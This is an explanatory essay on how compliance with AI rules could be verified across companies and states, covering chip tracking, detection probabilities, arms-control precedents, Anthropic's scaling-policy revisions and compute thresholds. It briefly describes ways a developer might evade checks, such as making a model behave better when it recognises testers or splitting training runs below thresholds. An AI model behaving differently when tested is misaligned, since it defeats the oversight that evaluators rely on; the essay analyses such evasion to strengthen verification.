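# Verifying responsible AI deployment across companies and countries

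## What verification means for AI

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence on whether another is keeping an agreed rule. In AI governance, the rule may come from a national law, a treaty or a company's public commitments, and the party being checked may be a company or a state. Other fields have long used verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies what states report about their nuclear activities, and auditors check company accounts. Most methods for AI are still research proposals, and they mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

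Most of the companies and governments involved have economic or political reasons to withhold information, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. Companies fear exposing the insights behind their competitive advantage, and states fear that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Different parties also hold the information about different steps in making and using a frontier model.

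### From chips to deployment

Developing a frontier model requires AI chips, which are processors designed to do neural-network arithmetic quickly and exchange data at high speed. Very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TSMC, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need; and ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Manufacturers and sellers therefore know much about how many chips exist and who bought them, and outsiders can reconstruct part of this information. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only at large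 sites.

Companies mount the chips in servers, connect the servers into a cluster, and house one or more clusters in a data centre. The owner may be the AI developer or a cloud company that rents the chips out. Data centres and their power sources are visible, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes, but outside observers cannot see what the chips are doing. Training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in the code and the data, according to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

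In a training run, the developer passes very large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights thousands or millions of times. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Shavit wrote of hundreds or thousands of chips working for weeks or months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that by early 2025 frontier development was already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer holds the data, the code and the weights, which are nearly everything worth knowing about the run. A cloud company can measure how much power its customer draws, which may be enough to tell training from other work but gives no detail about the model.

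An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Outside evaluators mostly get what Harack calls "black box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or weights. Governments' access varies. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In China, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of a company that offers a generative AI service to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

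Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and inference means running it to produce outputs. In public deployment, the developer offers the model through a website or programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to run. A developer that offers the model as a service can log users' requests and the model's responses, though some developers let customers choose to have none of this data kept. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to speed up its own AI research, and outsiders may see no sign of it.

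Testing the public product misses non-public uses and cannot establish what a developer is doing. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and make the model behave better for them, and that testers can learn little about a model's history from its answers. For example, a tester may find that a model is open to misuse without learning whether someone trained its safeguards away or they were never good enough. Many people inside the companies, however, know something about the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3, and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini.

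### Prover, verifier and declaration

Researchers borrow two terms from computer security, calling the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. When a regulator oversees a company, the company is the prover. Under an international agreement, the prover is a government, which may have to restrain the companies on its territory. The verifier can be a third party, such as the IAEA, or the other side, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other.

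Shavit describes the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption sets a high standard for verification, because a method that catches careless companies may be of little use against a government with skilled hackers and a reason to cheat.

Verification begins with a declaration in which the prover lists its chips, training runs, models and uses. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The account of use would include model weights, training and usage data, training code, and technical records such as the intermediate results of a computation. No company would hand such material to a rival's government, so the scheme relies on technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests on the material and learn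 only the result, which could be as little as a pass or fail. Facts about ownership are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A declaration is useful because it commits the prover to a definite account, which the verifier can then test for errors and omissions. It proves nothing by itself, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

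Verification comes after rule-making and before enforcement. Someone must first write a rule in testable terms, for example that a model must score below a set mark on a test of weapons knowledge. A verifier can then establish that a model meets the rule even if the rule does nothing to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent, so whether the rule works needs separate analysis. For enforcement, the IAEA mainly refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council, and leaves penalties to them. But verification and enforcement can overlap. Chips that physically cannot run a forbidden computation would do both, and a prover's refusal to cooperate may itself count as a breach.

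States can also make agreements without verification. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has verification or enforcement mechanisms, and treats both as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

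### Four questions about a declaration

The most explicit account of what a verifier has to establish is the one by Baker and colleagues, three of whose five authors work at the research institute RAND. It is a working paper of July 2025, without formal peer review at the time, and draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. The authors started from the IAEA's practice of verifying that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and adapted it until they had four questions:

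1. Were the declared models and outputs produced as claimed? A developer might declare one training run and have carried out another, or attribute answers to a model that did not generate them.
2. Do they have the required properties? A declaration can be honest and still describe a breach, such as a release without a required approval or training data with prohibited biological sequences.
3. Is all use of the known data centres accounted for? An owner might declare a cluster and leave out some of the work it did.
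4. Are there hidden chips? These could sit in a secret building, in an undeclared part of a known data centre, or in small groups across many places.

Under this scheme, a verifier concludes that all large-scale use complies with the rules if every declared large-scale use complies and there are no undeclared ones. The verifier can never be certain that either condition holds, so its conclusion is a probability, and a government might decide that 90% is enough. The two conditions also depend on each other. If a company claims to have served its customers with a large model but actually ran a somewhat smaller one, its declared work will still appear to fill its chips, while some of their capacity is free for undeclared use.

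The verifier has less to establish when a rule is narrow. To check a cap on how many chips an actor may own, it accepts the actor's declaration of ownership and looks only for hidden chips. To check that a company runs the model it advertises, it only has to confirm that the outputs came from that model. Bans are more demanding, because the verifier has to show that something did not happen anywhere. Even so, to enforce a ban on a certain kind of training, it could examine inference in less detail, provided it can reliably tell inference from training.

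### As strong as the weakest answer

A prover who wants to cheat needs only one way of doing it and will choose the way with the lowest risk. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of detecting a violation under each of the four questions, the probability for the whole scheme is roughly

P = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

In an invented example where three of the questions have a value of 0.9 and hidden chips have a value of 0.3, the scheme catches a violation about 30% of the time. Raising any of the other values to 0.99 doesn't change that rate.

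Several checks on the same question reinforce each other. If two methods of finding hidden chips each miss a violation 70% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it only 49% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore propose up to six "layers", each a group of similar methods that covers all four questions, so that no answer would depend on a single technique.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found more attention to chips already being monitored than to tracking new chips or locating hidden ones. Yet they expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

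The weakest-link rule is an approximation, and Baker and colleagues give its exceptions in footnotes. The main one is that small violations can add up. Suppose a rule applies to any project that uses more than an amount of computation T. A prover could do 0.6T in unreported time at a declared data centre and another 0.6T on hidden chips. Each part is below the threshold, but the project totals 1.2T. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer that sets the threshold for each part at half of T, so that two amounts below it cannot total more than T. Spreading a violation may raise or lower the risk of detection, because the verifier has more places to find it but less to find in each. Cost can also create an exception, since a prover may accept a riskier method if the safest one would require building a secret data centre.

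### Why only thousands of chips, over months

The framework applies to "large-scale" activity, which Baker and colleagues define as the amount of computation thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. Because the measure is total computation, 4,000 chips running for three months count the same as 2,000 similar chips running for six. Chips under one owner's control count together even when in different places.

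This is roughly the scale at which companies develop frontier models, and verification at this scale intrudes least on everyone else. AI chips are specialised and bulky, so accounting for them requires examining much less unrelated activity than accounting for training data and algorithms, which take up very little space, or electricity, which has countless other uses. A lower threshold would also extend verification to people's homes. One hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, so verifying the use of a few dozen AI chips would also require checking that no one had secretly collected a hundred gaming cards. Verifiers would also struggle to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, because they work from random samples and estimates.

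Baker and colleagues do not give an exact threshold. They leave it to policymakers to set one and revise it, because hardware that only industry owns today may be consumer hardware in a few years.

The restriction leaves gaps. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few people use it. Shavit adds that once somebody has trained a model in breach of a rule, copies of its weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. Some rules can be verified only in part. A verifier might confirm that 90% of a model's training data complies, but not that all of it does, because training on the last portion takes so little computing. Better chips and algorithms also keep reducing the cost of a given capability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the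 newest capabilities, so that others can understand them and prepare defences before they spread.

### Origins of the field

The earliest overview of AI verification that Baker and colleagues list is a 2020 work by Miles Brundage and co-authors on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. Brundage also co-authored the 2025 framework. Two works from 2023 considered computing hardware. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those that states had already managed. Shavit proposed a monitoring system in which inspectors compare records kept on the chips with the developer's account of its training. He intended it for governments overseeing companies and for countries checking each other.

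Longer reports aimed at treaties followed in 2024 and 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart focused on limits on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a training run. They would have preferred a goal such as international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but thought AI safety was too poorly understood. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, led by Harack and published in the same month as the RAND paper, outlined a scheme with special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and an additional data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. Harack's team expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

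A later paper by other researchers, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), uses the four-part framework to define its scope. It covers gathering evidence on whether declared work at known clusters is accurate and complete, but not hidden chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese, American and other researchers, instead groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and describes them as varying in maturity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

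## Does a stable agreement need verification?

The usual argument for verification is that a government will hold back its AI development only if it can tell that its rivals are doing the same. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if developed insecurely, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A country that takes precautions alone may fall behind and do little to reduce the danger, because the terrorists can use a system from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules because neither side wanted to fall behind the other.

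How much checking an agreement needs depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would comply. Suppose two rivals each score 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. If racing ahead of a restrained rival scores 2, neither wants to cheat, and each would race only for fear of being left behind. Holding back is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too, so some reassurance may be enough. If racing ahead scores 4, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement then holds only if cheating is likely enough to be penalized.

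### When complying pays

Let g be what a cheater gains if nobody detects the violation, c what it loses if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. Both g and c are measured against complying. The cheater can expect (1 − p)g − pc. Complying pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ g / (g + c).

In the example, undetected cheating raises the score from 3 to 4, so g = 1. If the rival responds to a violation by racing and imposing sanctions, the cheater's score might fall to 0, so c = 3. The probability of detection must then be at least 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. At 0.2 a cheater would still expect to gain, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

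Verification can therefore miss most violations and still deter them. A scheme that catches 30%, like the one in the earlier weakest-link example, would be enough here. But if a lead in AI were worth 9 instead of 1, with the same penalty, the required detection probability would be 0.75. Raising the penalty c to 9 while the gain g stays at 1 lowers the required probability to 0.1. With no penalty, even certain detection only removes the gain. Nobody knows the true values for advanced AI, and two governments may estimate them very differently.

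The formula also assumes that detection comes early enough to take away the gain. Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance each month of detecting a secret training run. Over six months, the chance is 26%, just above the required 25%. If the run takes only three months, the chance falls to 14% and cheating is worth the risk. The verifier would then need a monthly rate of about 9% to meet the requirement. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, similarly argues in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

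The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, include speed in a fuller model. One state can try to arm in secret over many short periods, while the other watches from outside. A limit on arms without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much more the cheater values having the new arms than being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the total value the deal creates for both sides. The cheater could be offered at most S for complying, so S is also the most it could forfeit. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

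To see the effect of speed, we can ignore k, treat δ as 1, and let S = 1 and G = 4. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other side must detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must detect at least three quarters.

Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming. This assumption fits a new fleet better than an AI model, which a company or ministry could use internally without announcing it. A violator that can hide its success as well as its preparations has less to fear than the formula implies.

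### When inspection exposes secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could accept enough inspection to deter cheating without losing anything. But real inspections reveal more. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

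Inspection involves what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. The monitoring side needs a minimum of openness before it can trust the deal. The inspected side can allow openness only up to the point where its rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than that limit, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

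Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials nevertheless read Saddam's refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and Coe and Vaynman believe this contributed to the 2003 war.

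Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers were able to limit large warships without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Similarly, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in 1964 but reached the SALT I agreements a few years later, once satellites had made missile silos easier to count.

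These naval and missile agreements had no inspections, but each side could gather its own evidence, which counts as verification in the sense used here. The agreements therefore don't prove that states can do without verification.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials understood that these rules would let the Soviet Union hide some violations, and judged the remaining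 risk acceptable.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ in period and type of weapon, and the arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off blocked some agreements, but there are too few of them to give more than a rough idea of how often it mattered more than domestic politics, which earlier scholars saw as the main obstacle.

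### The test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

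This supports the claim that states restrict what they can check. It also shows that demands for verification can be only loosely based on technical evidence. Daley points out that both figures, three and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a full ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave.

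The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without a standing verification system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. With so little chance of detection, even a modest military gain could make cheating worthwhile.

One violation does not prove that inspectors would have prevented it. Biological weapons are unusually hard to verify, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley attributes this difficulty to how hard it is to distinguish military from civilian uses of biotechnology and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. He draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how technologies with both kinds of use affect cooperation. Later talks on adding verification to the convention also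 failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

The convention is still in force, so an agreement can last for decades while one of its parties breaks it. Survival alone is therefore poor evidence that an unverified agreement is working.

### Why AI makes the trade-off harder

Daley places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. Like silos, they are visible, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the military. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

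Weights and algorithms make the problem worse because people can copy them. An inspector who can copy a model's weights can leave with the model, which is not true of an inspector who learns where a missile is. An important training method may be short enough to fit on a page. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be relatively safe where civilian companies own the sites and have no role in national security. Frontier AI does not fit this description well because private companies hold some of the most valuable secrets.

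If the trade-off works for AI as it has for weapons, states should find it easier to agree on limits they can check from outside, such as the number of large data centres, than on rules about training data or methods, which would require confidential tests to check.

Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. Daley argues that the analysis that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule of experiments from innocuous reports, especially when combined with data on electricity, hiring and supply chains. The inspected state then shares less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. The argument is plausible, but no AI agreement exists to test it on.

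In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker considered nuclear verification similar enough to AI verification to be a useful comparison. Nuclear verifiers have also had to cover both governments and companies, protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced adversaries, and account for dual-use items across whole countries. The main difference he saw in 2023 was that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority, which made them less likely to accept costly verification, but he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing. He also warned that many problems besides verification could make an AI treaty infeasible or undesirable.

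### Agreements that work without checks

If a party has nothing to gain from cheating, then g is zero or less and the compliance condition requires no detection. Incident hotlines come close to this case. A government that has lost control of an AI system may want its rival to know that the resulting cyberattack was an accident. The new US-China incident channel can therefore be useful even without verification, although either side can stay silent about an incident it would rather hide.

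Norms can also help. They raise c if other countries would condemn a violator, and they lower g if a government's own officials think the conduct is wrong. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that neither effect is guaranteed, particularly when officials expect to keep the violation secret.

There is also a precedent for putting cooperation before binding, verified treaties. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many strong advocates of legally binding arms control decided in the 1990s that they could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster through voluntary transparency, confidence-building measures and Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme of joint projects to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. But relations between Washington and Moscow had become much less hostile by then, so the same approach may achieve less between governments that see each other as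 their main competitor in AI.

Insisting on verification can also do harm. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable, as opponents of the test ban did with the possibility of hiding tests in underground cavities. A demand for certainty would have ruled out the INF Treaty. If a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, a government that insists on 95% may lose a good agreement for little benefit.

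Daley proposes that the United States and China declare and monitor very large training runs but remain free to carry them out, so that neither is taken by surprise. This asks less of each side than a cap on capabilities, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would still have reason to refuse, because giving warning would weaken its advantage. The case for doing without verification is therefore strongest for incident reports and joint research, and weakest for limits on developing frontier models, where cheating could bring a large advantage quickly.

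### Anthropic's conditional commitment to pause

AI companies face the same difficulty with each other. In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

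Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

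Anthropic's commitments to delay, now in an appendix, apply in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, a term tied to the ability to speed up AI research dramatically, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

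Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak or unknown safety measures, which is probably when the pressure to race would be greatest. Verification could narrow this gap by giving Anthropic evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

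People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong replied that the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy was "massive".

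Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and said this had also been true in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the clause about a significant lead and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Competitors can't rely on a freedom to pause as they could on a commitment to pause.

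Anthropic's rewrite of its rules is good evidence of how one company justifies conditional restraint, but weaker evidence that verification would bring the old commitment back. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had not yet arisen. A company that loosens its own rules also has an interest in citing its competitors as the reason.

Anthropic has since slowed its own AI work without a verified agreement. In November 2026, it paused general releases of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei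 (2026) still rejects stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

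## Turning "responsible" into claims that can be checked

Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model depend on phrases such as "significant lead", which two honest readers could apply differently. The word "responsible" is even harder to test. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, recounts that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected institutions in April 2026 and opened it to the public only after adding guardrails. In Dong's account, the company's claim to responsible stewardship was also a claim to the moral high ground. Outsiders can't measure stewardship, but with the right records they could establish who had access on which dates and whether the guardrails were running when public access began.

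Shih and colleagues first examine how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims", then discuss ways to verify them. Baker and colleagues say their methods can in principle verify a rule if it can be stated as measurable properties of the models, data and code in large-scale AI work. For example, a duty to halt a dangerous project becomes a ban on further development and deployment, both of which leave traces. Further development would create a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history, and further deployment would create new outputs from the dangerous model. A usable claim also needs dates, a method of measurement and a result that would prove it false.

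### Five claims and the evidence for them

A company's promise to develop and release AI responsibly might break down into five claims:

1. No training run above a set size went undeclared.
2. The company tested each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.
3. The released model is the one the company tested.
4. The promised safeguards are switched on.
5. Internal use follows the same rules.

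To determine whether a company left a training run undeclared, a verifier needs a complete list of the company's chips and an account of what they did throughout the period. The claim also has to define what counts as a run, because a developer might train two models, each below the limit, and then merge their weights. The European Commission (2025) addresses this in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act by adding up the compute used to produce all the weights that went into the merged model.

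A claim that a company tested a model before release can be checked mostly by comparing dates. The evidence is a record of the tests, including the model version, the tasks, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts, along with the date when outsiders first got access. Which kinds of access count depends on the definition of deployment. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for selected customers would count as deployment, but access for outside testers would not. The record would show that the company ran the tests in time, but a separate review would have to judge the quality of the tests.

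The simplest evidence that two models are the same is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. If the tested model and the deployed model have the same hash, their weights are identical. But changing one weight changes the hash, and developers update their models often. Requiring an exact match would mean new tests after every trivial update, so a rule has to state which changes matter. The amount of compute used for an update is a poor guide, because fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. California asks large developers to explain how they decide that they have "substantially modified" a model, so a verifier has to check each company against that company's own definition. The same weights can also behave differently with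 new instructions or tools, so the test record has to cover those too.

To check safeguards, a verifier can examine the live system's settings, send test requests from ordinary accounts, and sample the logs to see whether requests went through the promised filters. Suppose it draws 3,000 requests at random and finds that all of them went through the filters. If 0.1% of requests had bypassed them, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier can be fairly confident that bypasses are rarer than one in a thousand, provided the logs are complete. It doesn't know from this sample how often the filters catch what they should.

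California's definition of deployment excludes internal use, so the law separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. To test whether the same rules apply inside the company, a verifier would need a list of unreleased models, the date when staff began using each one, the access logs and the earlier test results. Deciding when use begins is difficult because engineers try out a model many times while training it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in AI research is easier to check because it depends on only two dates.

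### Measuring a training run

Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. For a language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

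The European Commission gives this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these P is the number of active parameters. A model with 2×10¹¹ active parameters and 2×10¹³ training tokens would need

6 × (2×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). California's law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The example's training compute is 2.4 times the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's. The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. According to the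 European Commission's *General FAQ*, this corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 chips with that peak speed ran for 6 million seconds, or 69 days, at 40% of it, they would do the same 2.4×10²⁵ operations. At 16%, they would do 9.6×10²⁴, just below the EU threshold. A verifier that knows only the number of chips and the dates can't tell these two runs apart.

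The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If a company reports 9×10²⁴, the true figure could therefore be 1.17×10²⁵ and the estimate would still be acceptable. A threshold is useful for identifying models far above it, but it cannot settle cases close to it.

### Why compute is a weakening proxy

A growing share of training does not fit the simple formula. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose the example model generates 10¹³ tokens and then trains on 2×10¹² of them. Generation takes 4×10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 2.4×10²⁴, so an estimate that counts only the training tokens would miss more than half of the compute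 used in this stage.

Regulators can correct the compute count. California's threshold explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But a correct count does not measure how much the model improved. Reinforcement learning aimed at programming may improve that skill far more than the same amount of compute spent on general text.

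Another gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission lets developers leave the larger model's training out of the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own total stays low.

Developers can also improve results after training by using more computation for inference. They can let a model reason at length, or have it produce many answers and select the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that current thresholds do not count this computation. If extra inference reduced the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴, the model would be at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's.

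Better algorithms make compute thresholds less effective even if nobody tries to avoid them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take between 2.8×10²¹ and 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and regulators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 9 to 3,600 to keep covering it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures progress as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of training compute. Because of that rise, developers can train more capable models each year while staying just below an unchanged threshold.

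*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This is a strong argument against using compute as the final measure of danger, but a weaker one against using it to decide which models to examine. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can count the chips that training requires, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. California's law reflects both advantages. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year and consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

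### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is closer to the harm that regulators want to prevent. It might forbid the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whatever its training cost. Testers can't experiment with real weapons, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory work or exercises in breaking into computers. The score depends on how they run the test.

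A testable rule has to fix the tasks, tools, number of attempts and margin of error in advance. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A rule that allows one attempt may therefore pass a model that a rule allowing 20 would stop. The number of tasks matters too. Suppose the limit is a success rate of 20% and a model completes 17 of 100 tasks. The margin of error runs from about 10% to 24%, so the result does not show whether the model is above or below the limit.

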